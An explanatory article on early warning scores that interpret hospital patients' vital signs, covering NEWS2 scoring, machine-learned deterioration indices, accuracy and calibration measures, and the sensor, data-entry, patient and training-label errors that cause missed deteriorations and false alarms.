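# Human oversight and validation controls for clinical AI systems that interpret vital signs

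## How vital signs become a risk score and an alert

Hospitals measure six vital signs in nearly every adult patient: heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen), temperature and level of consciousness. These often change before a patient gets seriously worse. An early warning score combines them, sometimes with other data, into one number used to rank patients by their risk of deterioration. Deterioration here means a worsening that leads to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, usually within 24 hours of the score. Most clinical AI systems that interpret vital signs are early warning scores that run as software in the electronic health record.

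Nurses added up the early risk scores by hand, later versions used weights that statisticians fitted to patient records, and the newest use machine learning. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) trace this history in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* and report that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate. Every such score misses some sick patients and flags some stable ones. Human oversight is the work staff do to catch these errors before a patient comes to harm, and validation is the testing a hospital uses to learn how many errors to expect.

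### From the bedside to a decision

Suppose a nurse on a medical ward counts a patient's breathing at 22 breaths a minute and reads an oxygen saturation of 93% on room air. The patient is awake and alert, with a systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two pressure figures) of 105 mmHg, a pulse of 112 a minute and a temperature of 38.4 °C. The nurse types these values into the record, or a connected monitor sends them. Software computes a score from them and notifies staff if the score reaches or exceeds the alert threshold. A clinician then examines the patient at the bedside and decides whether to give fluids, antibiotics or oxygen, arrange closer monitoring elsewhere, or change nothing.

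Responsibility for these steps is shared. Ward staff are responsible for the measurements and for what they enter in the record. The developer is responsible for the formula, including which data it uses, how much each item counts, and what outcome it predicts. The hospital has to make sure that the right field in the record feeds the right input, that the threshold suits its wards, and that the alert reaches somebody with the time and skill to act on it. The bedside clinician is responsible for clinical judgement and treatment.

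The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the human part of this process as a chain of recorder, recogniser and responder. Software takes over much of the recogniser's job. This saves arithmetic, but when no alert arrives, perhaps nobody has looked at the six numbers together.

Hospitals differ in the score that triggers an alert and in who receives it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Stanford Hospital that alerts a patient's nurse and physician when a commercial score reaches 65 out of 100. The two then hold a short structured meeting and work through a checklist of possible causes, but they are not required to take any particular action. St. Luke's, a network of 16 campuses in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, uses the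 same score. There, a score above 60 alerts a remote hub where a nurse monitors all patients, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke's Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests*. Some alerts also go straight to the care team or to the rapid response team, the staff who come to the bedside when a patient may be deteriorating.

### NEWS2, worked for one patient

Hospitals across the NHS in England use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) for adults. NEWS2 assigns each vital sign 0 to 3 points based on how far it is from a normal range, then adds 2 points if the patient is on supplemental oxygen. The total is the patient's score. The points below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), and the last two columns apply them to the patient above.

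| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or less; 25 or more | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, Scale 1 (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 93 | 2 |
| Air or oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – | Air | 0 |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 105 | 1 |
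| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | New confusion, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **8** |

A total score of 7 or more is the emergency threshold. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse immediately informs a member of the medical team who is at least a specialist registrar (a senior doctor in training). A team with critical care skills, including advanced airway management, then makes an emergency assessment and considers moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. Staff monitor the patient's vital signs continuously from then on.

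Lower totals bring a slower response and fewer measurements. At 5 or 6, the patient gets an urgent assessment and at least hourly observations. A score of 3 on any one vital sign also means hourly observations, with a review by the medical team. At 1 to 4, a registered nurse decides what to do, and the next observations are due within four to six hours. At 0, they can wait twelve hours. A patient wrongly scored 4 instead of 5 misses the urgent assessment, and the ward may not take another set of observations for several hours.

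No single reading in the worked example scores 3 points. Each is mildly or moderately abnormal, and only their total reaches the emergency band. This is the main argument for using a total rather than a rule that reacts to single extreme values. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach 12 points without one extreme reading. The drawback of a points table is its sharp cutoffs, which let small differences in readings change the response. Had the saturation been one percentage point higher, at 94%, and the pulse two beats per minute lower, at 110, the total would have been 6, which calls for an urgent assessment rather than an emergency one.

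One input to NEWS2, the choice of oxygen saturation scale, is a clinical decision rather than a measurement. Some patients, most often those with chronic lung disease, retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can harm them. Doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92% in these patients, and NEWS2 has a separate Scale 2 on which 93% on room air scores 0. The patient in the worked example would total 6 on that scale. A competent clinician must choose the scale and record the choice, because the vital signs alone do not show which one applies. Churpek and colleagues could not reconstruct this choice from stored data, so they compared their own score with the original 2012 version of NEWS.

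The working group behind the original score set the points by reviewing earlier scores and adjusting them using clinical opinion. It then chose the thresholds after looking at how often each would trigger and how well the score predicted death in hospital. The College therefore acts as the developer in the NHS, and it asks hospitals that automate NEWS2 not to change the points or thresholds. Hospitals decide locally how to organise the response. NEWS2 does not apply to children under 16 or in pregnancy, and it may be unreliable after spinal cord injury. A clinician's concern overrides a low score. A clinician who thinks a score is too high should consult a more senior colleague, and staff should record any reason for not acting on a score.

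### Scores fitted to past patients

NEWS2 leaves out much of the information a hospital has about a patient. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, Joshi, Wood and colleagues (2026), who work at an NHS trust in Wigan, note that it omits age, frailty and laboratory results, among other things. They also describe how a patient whose breathing rate is always high can trigger an alert at round after round even though nothing has changed. A machine-learned score, whose weights an algorithm has fitted to past patient records, can use more data, including whether readings are rising or falling.

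Stanford and St. Luke's use the Epic Deterioration Index. Its developer, Epic Systems, also sells the electronic record and holds 41.3% of the American inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The index uses 31 clinical measures from the record, including laboratory results, to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Where nurses take observations every four hours, most recalculations reuse earlier vital signs.

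*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) describes the index as an ordinal logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. "Ordinal" means that the outcomes are ranked by severity. In the standard form, the probability of an outcome at least as severe as a given grade is 1 / (1 + e^(c − s)), where s is the weighted sum and c is the cut-off for that grade. More severe grades have higher cut-offs.

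The Epic index predicts two outcomes, an escalation of care within 12 hours and death within 38 hours. Escalation covers transfers to intensive care and calls to the rapid response or resuscitation team. Because there are two outcomes, Epic lets each hospital set a medium-risk and a high-risk threshold.

Patel and colleagues report that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals. A customer can run the models as delivered or refit them to its own data. A hospital that refits the weights takes on part of the developer's job. Either way, the hospital must choose the thresholds itself, whereas the Royal College of Physicians has already set them for NEWS2.

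eCARTv5 uses a more flexible method on more data. It has 97 inputs: vital signs and their trends, laboratory values, age, body mass index, time of day, and notes by nurses and respiratory therapists, such as the percentage of oxygen a patient receives. The outcome is death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Churpek and colleagues trained it on 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals in Illinois, and it produces a new score each time a new observation enters the record.

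eCARTv5 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the highest breathing rate of the past day was above 24, and assigns a risk to each final group. A single tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their predictions. The model can give a pulse of 112 more weight when a patient's blood pressure has been falling than when it is steady, whereas NEWS2 gives that pulse 2 points in both cases. The inputs that mattered most were still close to the vital signs: the highest breathing rate and lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, the oxygen delivered, and the heart rate.

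Two design choices affect how a clinician should read the score. First, the program discards physiologically impossible values and carries the last earlier value forward, so a score can be based on old data. (Blood gas and lactate results expire after 24 hours because doctors tend to order them only for patients who are already getting worse.) Second, because deterioration is rare, the developers removed uneventful periods from the training data until half of the remaining periods preceded a deterioration. They then rescaled the output to a range of 0 to 100, but the score is not a percentage risk. In their retrospective test, deterioration followed only 9.0% of scores of 93 or higher.

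### Monitors, wearables and language models

These scores are separate from the devices that supply their data. The Inquirer's article on St. Luke's confuses the two, describing a monitor on the patient's finger that collects vital signs and laboratory results and assigns the index. A finger probe measures oxygen saturation and pulse. The index is software in the record, and it would work on values that a nurse had typed in.

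A continuous bedside monitor measures a few vital signs every second and sounds an alarm when one crosses a limit. The alarm indicates a current abnormality, while an early warning score combines several signs to forecast the patient's condition over the next few hours. Wearable sensors also take measurements, which a hospital may or may not feed into a score. More measurement does not guarantee better scoring, and the Royal College of Physicians warns that charting can lapse when a patient moves to continuous monitoring. It asks staff to keep entering a full set of vital signs, at least hourly for a patient who had scored 5 or more.

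A general language model, the kind behind chat assistants, can also take vital signs as text and write an opinion on the patient. It has no points table, and its developer has not fitted its weights to the outcome being predicted. Its answer can change with the wording of the request. Accuracy figures for NEWS2, the Epic index or eCARTv5 do not apply to it.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

An invented hospital makes the accuracy measures concrete. Call it the example hospital. It has 10,000 patient-days a month, one patient-day being one patient on a ward for one day. On 200 of them deterioration follows within 24 hours. Its scoring system either flags a patient-day or does not, and at the current threshold the month looks like this:

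| | Deterioration follows | No deterioration follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| No alert | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorations that the system flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The other 80 are misses. Specificity is the share of uneventful patient-days that the system does not flag, here 9,310 of 9,800, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that precede a deterioration, here 120 of 610, or about 20%.

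A specificity of 95% sounds high, and yet four alerts in five are false. The reason is the rarity of the event. Five per cent of 9,800 is a bigger number than 60% of 200. With p for the share of patient-days that precede a deterioration, the relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If only 100 patient-days in the month preceded a deterioration, the system would have a positive predictive value of about 11% at the same sensitivity and specificity. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a positive predictive value measured at another hospital with sicker patients will apply to its own.

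For the staff, 610 alerts a month means about 20 a day, of which four are correct. Another two to three deteriorations a day occur without any alert. Byrd and colleagues express the alert burden as the number needed to evaluate, which is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. In this example, staff make about five bedside assessments for each deterioration found. If anything, the example overstates how accurate the alerts would be. Joshi and colleagues measured a positive predictive value of 16% for NEWS2 at 7 or more in their hospital, and eCARTv5 reached 14.2% at the higher of its two thresholds, though neither study counted by patient-days.

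Overall accuracy, the share of all classifications that are correct, is a poor measure here because a system that never sent an alert would score 98%, while the example hospital's system scores 94.3%.

All these figures apply to a single threshold. A lower threshold would catch more deteriorations but send more false alerts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false alert rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The example hospital's threshold is the point on the curve with 60% sensitivity and a 5% false alert rate. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that goes on to deteriorate has a higher score than a randomly chosen case that does not. A perfect ranking gives an area of 1, and a random ranking gives 0.5. The area includes thresholds that no ward would use, so two scores with equal areas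 can perform quite differently at the threshold a hospital has set.

The area also depends only on rank order. If correct risk estimates were all doubled, so that 5% became 10% and 10% became 20%, every estimate would be wrong but the area would stay the same. Checking calibration, the agreement between stated risk and observed frequency, would reveal the error. If the software assigns a 10% risk to 500 patient-days, deterioration should follow about 50 of them. Byrd and colleagues found that the Epic index consistently overestimated risk in eight Midwestern hospitals. Poor calibration matters most where clinicians read the score as a probability, and less where staff see only whether it has crossed a threshold that the hospital chose from its own data.

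All of these numbers can change depending on whether scores or hospital stays are counted. Byrd and colleagues assessed the same index on the same stays both ways. When they counted every score separately, deterioration followed 0.7% of scores and the area under the curve was 0.759. When they counted each stay once, by its highest score, deterioration occurred in 10.3% of stays and the area was 0.685. Both methods are valid. Counting by score is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift, while counting by stay better shows whether the system ever identified the right patient. A developer's accuracy figure means little unless the hospital knows which method was used.

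## How these systems misjudge a patient's condition

An early warning score can be too low for a patient who is getting worse, so that staff get no alert (false reassurance), or too high for a stable patient, which causes a false alarm. The example hospital has 80 missed deteriorations and 490 false alarms a month. No system could avoid all of these errors, since some patients collapse with little warning and others look ill and recover, but many of them have causes that a hospital can look for. The causes below follow the order in which the data travel: the sensor, the record, the patient's circumstances, and the outcome that the developer trained the model to predict.

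### Oxygen readings and skin tone

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip. Haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen, so the device can estimate oxygen saturation from the ratio of red to infrared absorption. The reference method is to measure saturation in a sample of arterial blood with a blood gas machine.

Pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the error to light sources that emit a range of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs shorter wavelengths more strongly than longer ones, which changes the mix of light reaching the sensor and makes the oxygen reading too high. A pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*,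 supports this account. As oxygen levels fell, standard devices overestimated them by a growing margin in darker-skinned participants. A prototype using lasers, which emit close to a single wavelength, showed almost no difference between skin tones.

Researchers had reported for decades that skin tone affects pulse oximeter readings when a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* brought the problem wide attention. The study looked at patients whose oximeter read 92 to 96%, a range many wards would accept. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

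Race is a rough proxy for skin tone, and later work measured skin tone directly. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip devices on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer and paired each oximeter reading with an arterial sample, giving 11,018 pairs. At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

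Differences of that size matter because readings also scatter at random around the true value. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the device's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Without bias, 16% of readings would exceed 94%, and an upward bias of 1.5 points would raise that share to 40%.

When the true saturation was 92% or less, the worst of the five devices showed more than 94% in 62.2% of readings in darker skin and 26.9% in lighter skin. False alarms, however, became less common as skin got darker. Accuracy also varied widely between devices, and in lighter skin alone the share of low saturations missed ranged from 1.2% to 26.9%.

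These figures do not apply directly to a hospital ward. The devices were cheap oximeters that the NHS had lent to patients at home during the pandemic, and the patients tested were on ventilators, many probably with poor circulation in their fingers, which is known to worsen the bias. Martin and colleagues did not test the monitors that hospitals use, but they cite a study of a hospital-grade oximeter, with 12 patients and 350 paired readings, that also found considerable overestimation in darker skin. Of two earlier studies with about 400 patients each, one found a larger bias in darker skin and the other found no effect, but both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone. The direction of the error is fairly well established, but its size on any given ward depends on the device.

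On NEWS2, a bias of up to 1.5 percentage points in the saturation reading changes the total score by at most one point, because the scoring bands for saturation are two percentage points wide. One point can still change the response, since a true saturation of 91% scores 3, which is enough by itself to require hourly observations and a medical review, but a reading of 92% scores 2, which is not enough. A machine-learned score also underestimates the risk of a patient whose true saturation is 92% but whose reading is 94%, because it assigns that patient the average risk of all past patients with a reading of 94%.

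The bias also affects software that counts events in the oxygen signal. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of sleep recordings in which oxygen-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A ward system that counts dips in saturation would have the same weakness.

### What manufacturers have to show

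The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on a range of skin tones, but few reported doing so. Johns Hopkins researchers found that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review.

In January 2025 the agency proposed stricter testing in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). The draft recommends at least 150 participants, two methods of assessing skin tone, and a label for devices that perform comparably across groups. In April 2026 the agency's website still marked it as a draft, not for implementation. The draft would accept a difference in bias of 1.5 percentage points across a wide range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues point out that this is the upper end of what they measured, and that differences of this size were associated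 with large differences in how often oximeters missed low oxygen.

They also criticise the usual accuracy figure, the root mean square error, because it combines bias with random scatter, and the scatter is so much larger that a skin-tone bias barely shows. For example, Philips (2026) reports an error of 1.6% for a sensor that the FDA cleared in July, but that figure alone does not show whether accuracy varies with skin tone. More usefully, Philips also claims that accuracy varied by less than 0.5% between light and dark skin groups. Medtronic (2026) announced clearance of a redesigned oximeter in June and noted that the International Organization for Standardization had just published a revised standard. The old standard required readings from only ten people and set no requirement on skin tone. Both announcements are company claims about new products, and most wards will go on using older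 sensors for years.

### Breathing rates and moving patients

Most wards have devices to measure pulse, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and temperature, but someone usually has to measure breathing rate by watching the chest and counting breaths, preferably for a full minute. A busy nurse may write down a typical number instead.

Hospital records suggest that staff often record breathing rates without counting them. Shamout (2023), in *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System*, trained models on 673,041 sets of observations from a hospital in Abu Dhabi, in which the middle half of the breathing rates ran from 18 to 20 breaths per minute. Arnolds, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection*, found the same range on maternity wards in Chicago, with a median of 18 both in women who later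 deteriorated and in those who did not. Counted rates should vary more. Nissen, Candel and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Age on Predictive Performance of National Early Warning Score*, found a middle half from 14 to 20 in two Danish emergency departments, where nurses had left the breathing rate blank for 27% of patients, compared with 4% for oxygen saturation and 6% for temperature.

This evidence is circumstantial, since none of these researchers watched the nurses at work. The patients also differed between hospitals. A nurse who counts breaths for 30 seconds and doubles the result can record only even numbers, which would account for some of the bunching at 18 and 20.

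Even so, breathing rate predicted deterioration better than any other single measurement in Chicago, with an area under the curve of 0.72, and was the second most important input to the best model in Abu Dhabi. Breathing rate can still predict deterioration if most entries are defaults entered out of habit, because the unusual values are the ones somebody counted. A recorded rate of 26 is probably real, while a recorded 18 may just be the default. The errors therefore mostly make patients look healthier than they are, because NEWS2 gives no points for any rate from 12 to 20.

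Movement tends to produce the opposite error. An oximeter relies on the small change in light absorption with each heartbeat. When a patient shivers or moves a hand, the blood in the finger shifts and creates a false pulse in both colours of light. The ratio between the two signals then drifts towards a value that the device converts to a saturation of about 85%, whatever the true figure. Monitors that derive the breathing rate from chest electrodes can also count an arm movement as a breath. A nurse at the bedside would see the patient moving and wait for a steady reading. Software that takes values straight from the monitor may score the first number it gets. Checks on the incoming signal can remove many of these false readings.

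### Errors in the record

A correct reading can still reach the software late or in the wrong form. Suppose a nurse takes observations at 4:00 and again at 8:00 but does not enter the second set until 9:30. Between 8:00 and 9:30 the software still uses the 4:00 values, which are five and a half hours old by the end. Its risk score will be too low if the patient has been getting worse, or too high if treatment has started to work.

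Typing errors can also raise or lower the score. The NEWS2 patient from the previous section had a breathing rate of 22 and a temperature of 38.4 °C, and scored 8. If the nurse types 12 for the breathing rate, the total falls to 6. If the nurse swaps two digits and enters 34.8 for the temperature, the software scores the patient as dangerously cold and the total rises to 10. Both wrong values are physiologically possible, so a filter for impossible numbers would not catch them.

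Software can misread vital signs when another system sends them in a different unit from the one it expects. Even a single dataset can mix units. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) lists systolic pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), mean arterial pressure in kilopascals and temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Its median arterial pressure of 8.5 kilopascals is about 64 mmHg, but software expecting mmHg would read it as 8.5 mmHg, a level at which a patient would have almost no circulation. Such an error affects every patient at once, which makes it easier to notice.

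Shamout discarded 24% of the remaining observation sets during data cleaning because they had implausible readings or more than two missing values, so the share with implausible readings may be lower than 24%. The published accuracy figures exclude all of these sets, but a live system has to handle such data.

Missing values are harder to see, because the software often fills them in. In the Danish data, 38% of patients lacked at least one of the measurements that the score requires. A hospital's software can refuse to calculate a score, carry forward an old value, as eCARTv5 does, or insert a typical one. Shamout inserted the average for most vital signs but treated a missing level of consciousness as "alert" and a missing oxygen entry as "no oxygen". The level of consciousness was missing from about 124,500 (18.5%) of the sets of vital signs used for training. Where nurses recorded it,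 1.9% of patients were not fully alert. If the proportion was the same where it was missing, the software treated drowsy or unresponsive patients as "alert" in about 2,400 sets, making each early warning score 3 points too low.

Some evidence suggests that missing values do not mean a patient is well. Nissen and colleagues excluded patients with neither a pulse nor a blood pressure on record, and 2.8% of them died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of those who stayed in the study. López Alcaraz and colleagues also inserted typical values, but they added a marker for each one, which NEWS2 does not have, so that a model can treat a guess differently from a measurement.

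The effects on the same patient add up as follows. Only the entries named in the first column change.

| What reaches the software | NEWS2 total | Response |
|---|---|---|
| True readings | 8 | Emergency assessment |
| Breathing rate entered as 18 | 6 | Urgent assessment |
| Saturation reads 96% | 6 | Urgent assessment |
| Breathing rate entered as 18 and saturation reads 96% | 4 | Registered nurse decides; next observations within four to six hours |
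| True readings, scored on the oxygen scale for carbon dioxide retention | 6 | Urgent assessment |
| Temperature typed as 34.8 °C | 10 | Emergency assessment |

Together, the two errors halve the total, and a patient who needed an emergency team may wait six hours for the next set of observations. Neither entry looks odd. The recorded saturation of 96% is three points above the true figure, which is more than the average skin-tone bias, but bias and random scatter together can produce an error that large. The pulse, temperature and blood pressure are still abnormal, and a clinician who looked at all six numbers might well be worried, but the total is no longer high enough to prompt that check.

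### The same numbers in different patients

Accurate readings can still mislead when the formula assumes a different kind of patient. NEWS2 has two oxygen scales for this reason. A patient with chronic lung disease may normally have a saturation of 90%, which scores 3 on the ordinary scale but 0 on the scale for patients who retain carbon dioxide. A saturation of 97% on supplemental oxygen scores 0 on the first scale but 3 on the second, where it counts as too much oxygen.

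Scoring a patient on the wrong oxygen saturation scale can harm the patient as well as distort the total score. On the ordinary scale, a patient who retains carbon dioxide sets off false alarms at a saturation that is normal for them, and staff may respond by giving oxygen that makes the patient worse. The scale meant for these patients hides a real fall in saturation when it is used for anyone else.

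**Pregnancy** changes both the normal ranges for vital signs and the dangers to the patient. Arnolds and colleagues compared six scores on 19,611 women on maternity wards, of whom 43 went to intensive care or died. A score of 5 or more on the original NEWS identified 34% of these deteriorations. Obstetric scores generally did better at their own thresholds, and one identified 61%, though with more false alarms. An early version of eCART ranked patients by risk most accurately, with an area under the curve of 0.86 against 0.72 for NEWS, even though its developers had not trained it on pregnant patients. Because so few women deteriorated, the exact order of the scores is uncertain.

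Blood pressure probably explains part of the problem. NEWS and NEWS2 give no points for any systolic pressure from 111 to 219 mmHg, so a pressure of 165 adds nothing to the total for a woman with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that can cause seizures and stroke. In Chicago, 28% of the women who deteriorated had a hypertensive disorder, compared with 6% of those who did not. Obstetric scores can also include a persistent headache or a nurse's unease, but the researchers could not recover either from the stored data.

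Deterioration is rare on these wards, so false alarms are hard to avoid with any score. The early eCART reached 41% sensitivity at 97% specificity. If 0.2% of observations preceded a deterioration, just under 3% of its alarms would be correct.

NEWS2 excludes **children under 16** because its formula can badly misjudge their condition. A healthy baby may have a breathing rate of 40, a pulse of 130 and a systolic pressure of 85. NEWS2 would give these 3, 2 and 3 points, for a total of 8, the same as the feverish adult. A pulse of 70 would score nothing, although it is dangerously slow for a baby. A hospital that puts all its patients' data into one scoring system needs to be sure that the software enforces the age limit.

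**Old age** changes the risk associated with a given score. Nissen and colleagues calibrated the original NEWS to deaths in hospital among 14,809 Danish patients. Across three age groups, the calibrated score severely underestimated the risk for patients above 80 and overestimated it for those below 65. Roughly, the predicted odds of death had to be doubled for the oldest group and cut to less than a third for the youngest. The pattern was similar in 50,448 Dutch patients. When age was added to the formula, the estimated risk for a score of 4 was 6 to 8% at age 84 and below 6% at age 76.

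NEWS leaves out age because its developers considered the evidence for including it and were not convinced. This has the practical advantage that the score responds only to a patient's current condition, whereas an age term would push many older patients towards the alert threshold before anything had changed. But without age in the score, a hospital cannot treat the same total as the same risk in a 30-year-old and an 85-year-old.

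**Medicines** can hide a warning sign. Beta-blockers, common drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, slow the heart and limit how far it speeds up during an infection or a bleed. If the NEWS2 patient took one and had a pulse of 88 instead of 112, the total would be 6. If paracetamol had also brought the temperature down to 37.8 °C, the total would be 5, though the infection would be just as serious. A beta-blocker can also lower a well patient's resting pulse to 48, which adds a point. NEWS2 has no input for medicines, and López Alcaraz and colleagues left them out of a model with 801 other inputs because drugs and doses were too complex to encode. They acknowledge that an intensive care doctor would normally consider a patient's medicines.

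### Intensive care as a stand-in for illness

Training a machine-learned score requires a recorded event. Patient records have no field for whether a patient was getting worse, so developers use time-stamped events, usually death or transfer to intensive care.

In Shamout's training data, 31,431 observation sets came within 24 hours of a deterioration. In 31,088 of them the patient went to intensive care, and the other 343 counted only because the patient died. A model trained on these labels is effectively predicting transfers to intensive care.

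Whether a patient is transferred to intensive care depends not only on how ill they are, but also on whether a bed is free, whether a doctor wants the transfer, and whether intensive care is appropriate for them. In Chicago, every patient who needed a ventilator or drugs to support blood pressure went to intensive care, and the attending physician decided whether to transfer anyone else. Staff also often moved women at risk to the labour ward for closer monitoring. Their cases counted as uneventful unless they later went to intensive care or died.

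The Danish figures show how much this depends on age:

| Age | Died in hospital | Went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 65–80 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Above 80 | 6.5% | 3.0% |

Patients under 65 had about four intensive care admissions for every death, while patients over 80 had about one for every two deaths. Age was the strongest predictor of death but did not help predict intensive care admission once the early warning score was known. A model trained mostly on transfers to intensive care would therefore rate the risk of an 85-year-old much like that of a 70-year-old, although the older patient is nearly twice as likely to die. Some of the difference in admissions reflects sound decisions to avoid treatment that a frail patient would not want or survive. The training data do not distinguish those patients from ones who needed an intensive care bed and did not get it.

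The same problem distorts the accuracy figures. Suppose that at the example hospital another 50 patient-days a month involve someone who becomes just as ill but stays on the ward, because intensive care is full or because early treatment works, and that the system flags 10 of them. The hospital counts those 10 as false alarms and the other 40 as correctly unflagged. The system's measured sensitivity is 60%. If the hospital counted all 50 as deteriorations, sensitivity would be 130 out of 250, or 52%.

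Predicting what doctors will do can also be easier than predicting illness. The model built by López Alcaraz and colleagues had an area under the curve of 0.97 for invasive mechanical ventilation within 24 hours, but only 0.76 for severe low oxygen. More than half of the samples already involved invasive ventilation, which was one of the model's inputs. A patient on a ventilator today is likely to be on one tomorrow, so the 0.97 partly reflects treatment that had already started. A hospital comparing products should ask which event a high accuracy figure refers to and whether the patients had already experienced it.

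### General language models

López Alcaraz and colleagues also tested general language models against clinicians. They drew 20 cases at random from their intensive care data and asked four yes-or-no questions about each: whether the patient would die during the stay, receive drugs to raise blood pressure, need invasive ventilation, or have kidney dysfunction. Four clinicians with intensive care experience and two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the questions. The researchers compared all the answers with the curve of their own trained model.

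Four clinicians were each compared with the trained model on four questions. Of these 16 comparisons, the clinicians beat the model in two, matched it in five and did worse in nine. In eight comparisons, the language models beat the trained model in one, matched it in two and did worse in five. After seeing the trained model's probabilities, the clinicians beat it in six of 16 comparisons, and the language models beat it in three of eight.

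The researchers also report that the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rose by an average of 12% for clinicians and 16% for language models when they had the trained model's output. The example hospital's system has a Youden index of 0.60 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.55.

Twenty cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. About 15% of patients in the full dataset died during their stay, so a random sample of 20 would contain about three deaths, and recognising one more of them would raise sensitivity by 33 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because the clinicians worked from a PDF of tables and a heart tracing, without being able to examine the patient, while the language models did not get the tracing. The clinicians improved on a second look at the same cases, and the repetition may explain some of the gain. Two of the four questions asked about treatment decisions,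 which the researchers acknowledge vary between doctors.

The comparison gives hospitals reason to be cautious. On identical tables of clinical data, the two language models did no better than clinicians who could not see the patient, and usually did worse than a model trained for the task. The comparison includes no estimate of how often either language model would call a sick ward patient stable. A yes-or-no answer also gives the hospital no threshold to adjust, and asking for a percentage would not solve this unless someone had checked the percentages against outcomes. The language models improved when given the trained model's output, but a language model that follows a good score will probably follow a bad one too, and automation bias puts clinicians at the same risk.

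### Which errors lead where

Several of these causes work in both directions, depending on the patient. The table gives the usual effect of each.

| Cause | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Oximeter bias | Darker skin with low saturation | More often in lighter skin |
| Breathing rate entered by habit | Fast breathing recorded as normal | Rarely |
| Movement at the sensor | Rarely | Saturation reads too low, or extra breaths counted |
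| Late entry | Patient has worsened since the last set | Patient has improved since the last set |
| Missing value replaced by a normal one | Abnormal sign disappears | Rarely |
| Typing or unit error | Value lands in the normal range | Value lands outside it |
| Wrong NEWS2 oxygen scale | Low saturation scored as acceptable | Usual saturation scored as low |
| Pregnancy | Dangerously high blood pressure scores nothing | Normal changes in pulse and pressure score points |
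| Childhood | Slow pulse looks normal | Normal fast pulse and breathing score points |
| Age | Risk underestimated above 80 | Risk overestimated below 65 |
| Heart-slowing drugs | Fast pulse does not appear | Slow resting pulse scores points |
| Intensive care transfer as training target | Patients whom doctors seldom transfer | Patients whom doctors transfer as a precaution |

Hospitals can find false alarms more easily than false reassurance. A false alarm brings a clinician to the bedside, where they may see that the probe has slipped or that the patient always breathes fast. False reassurance prompts no such check, so the cause of the error may stay hidden until somebody reviews the case.

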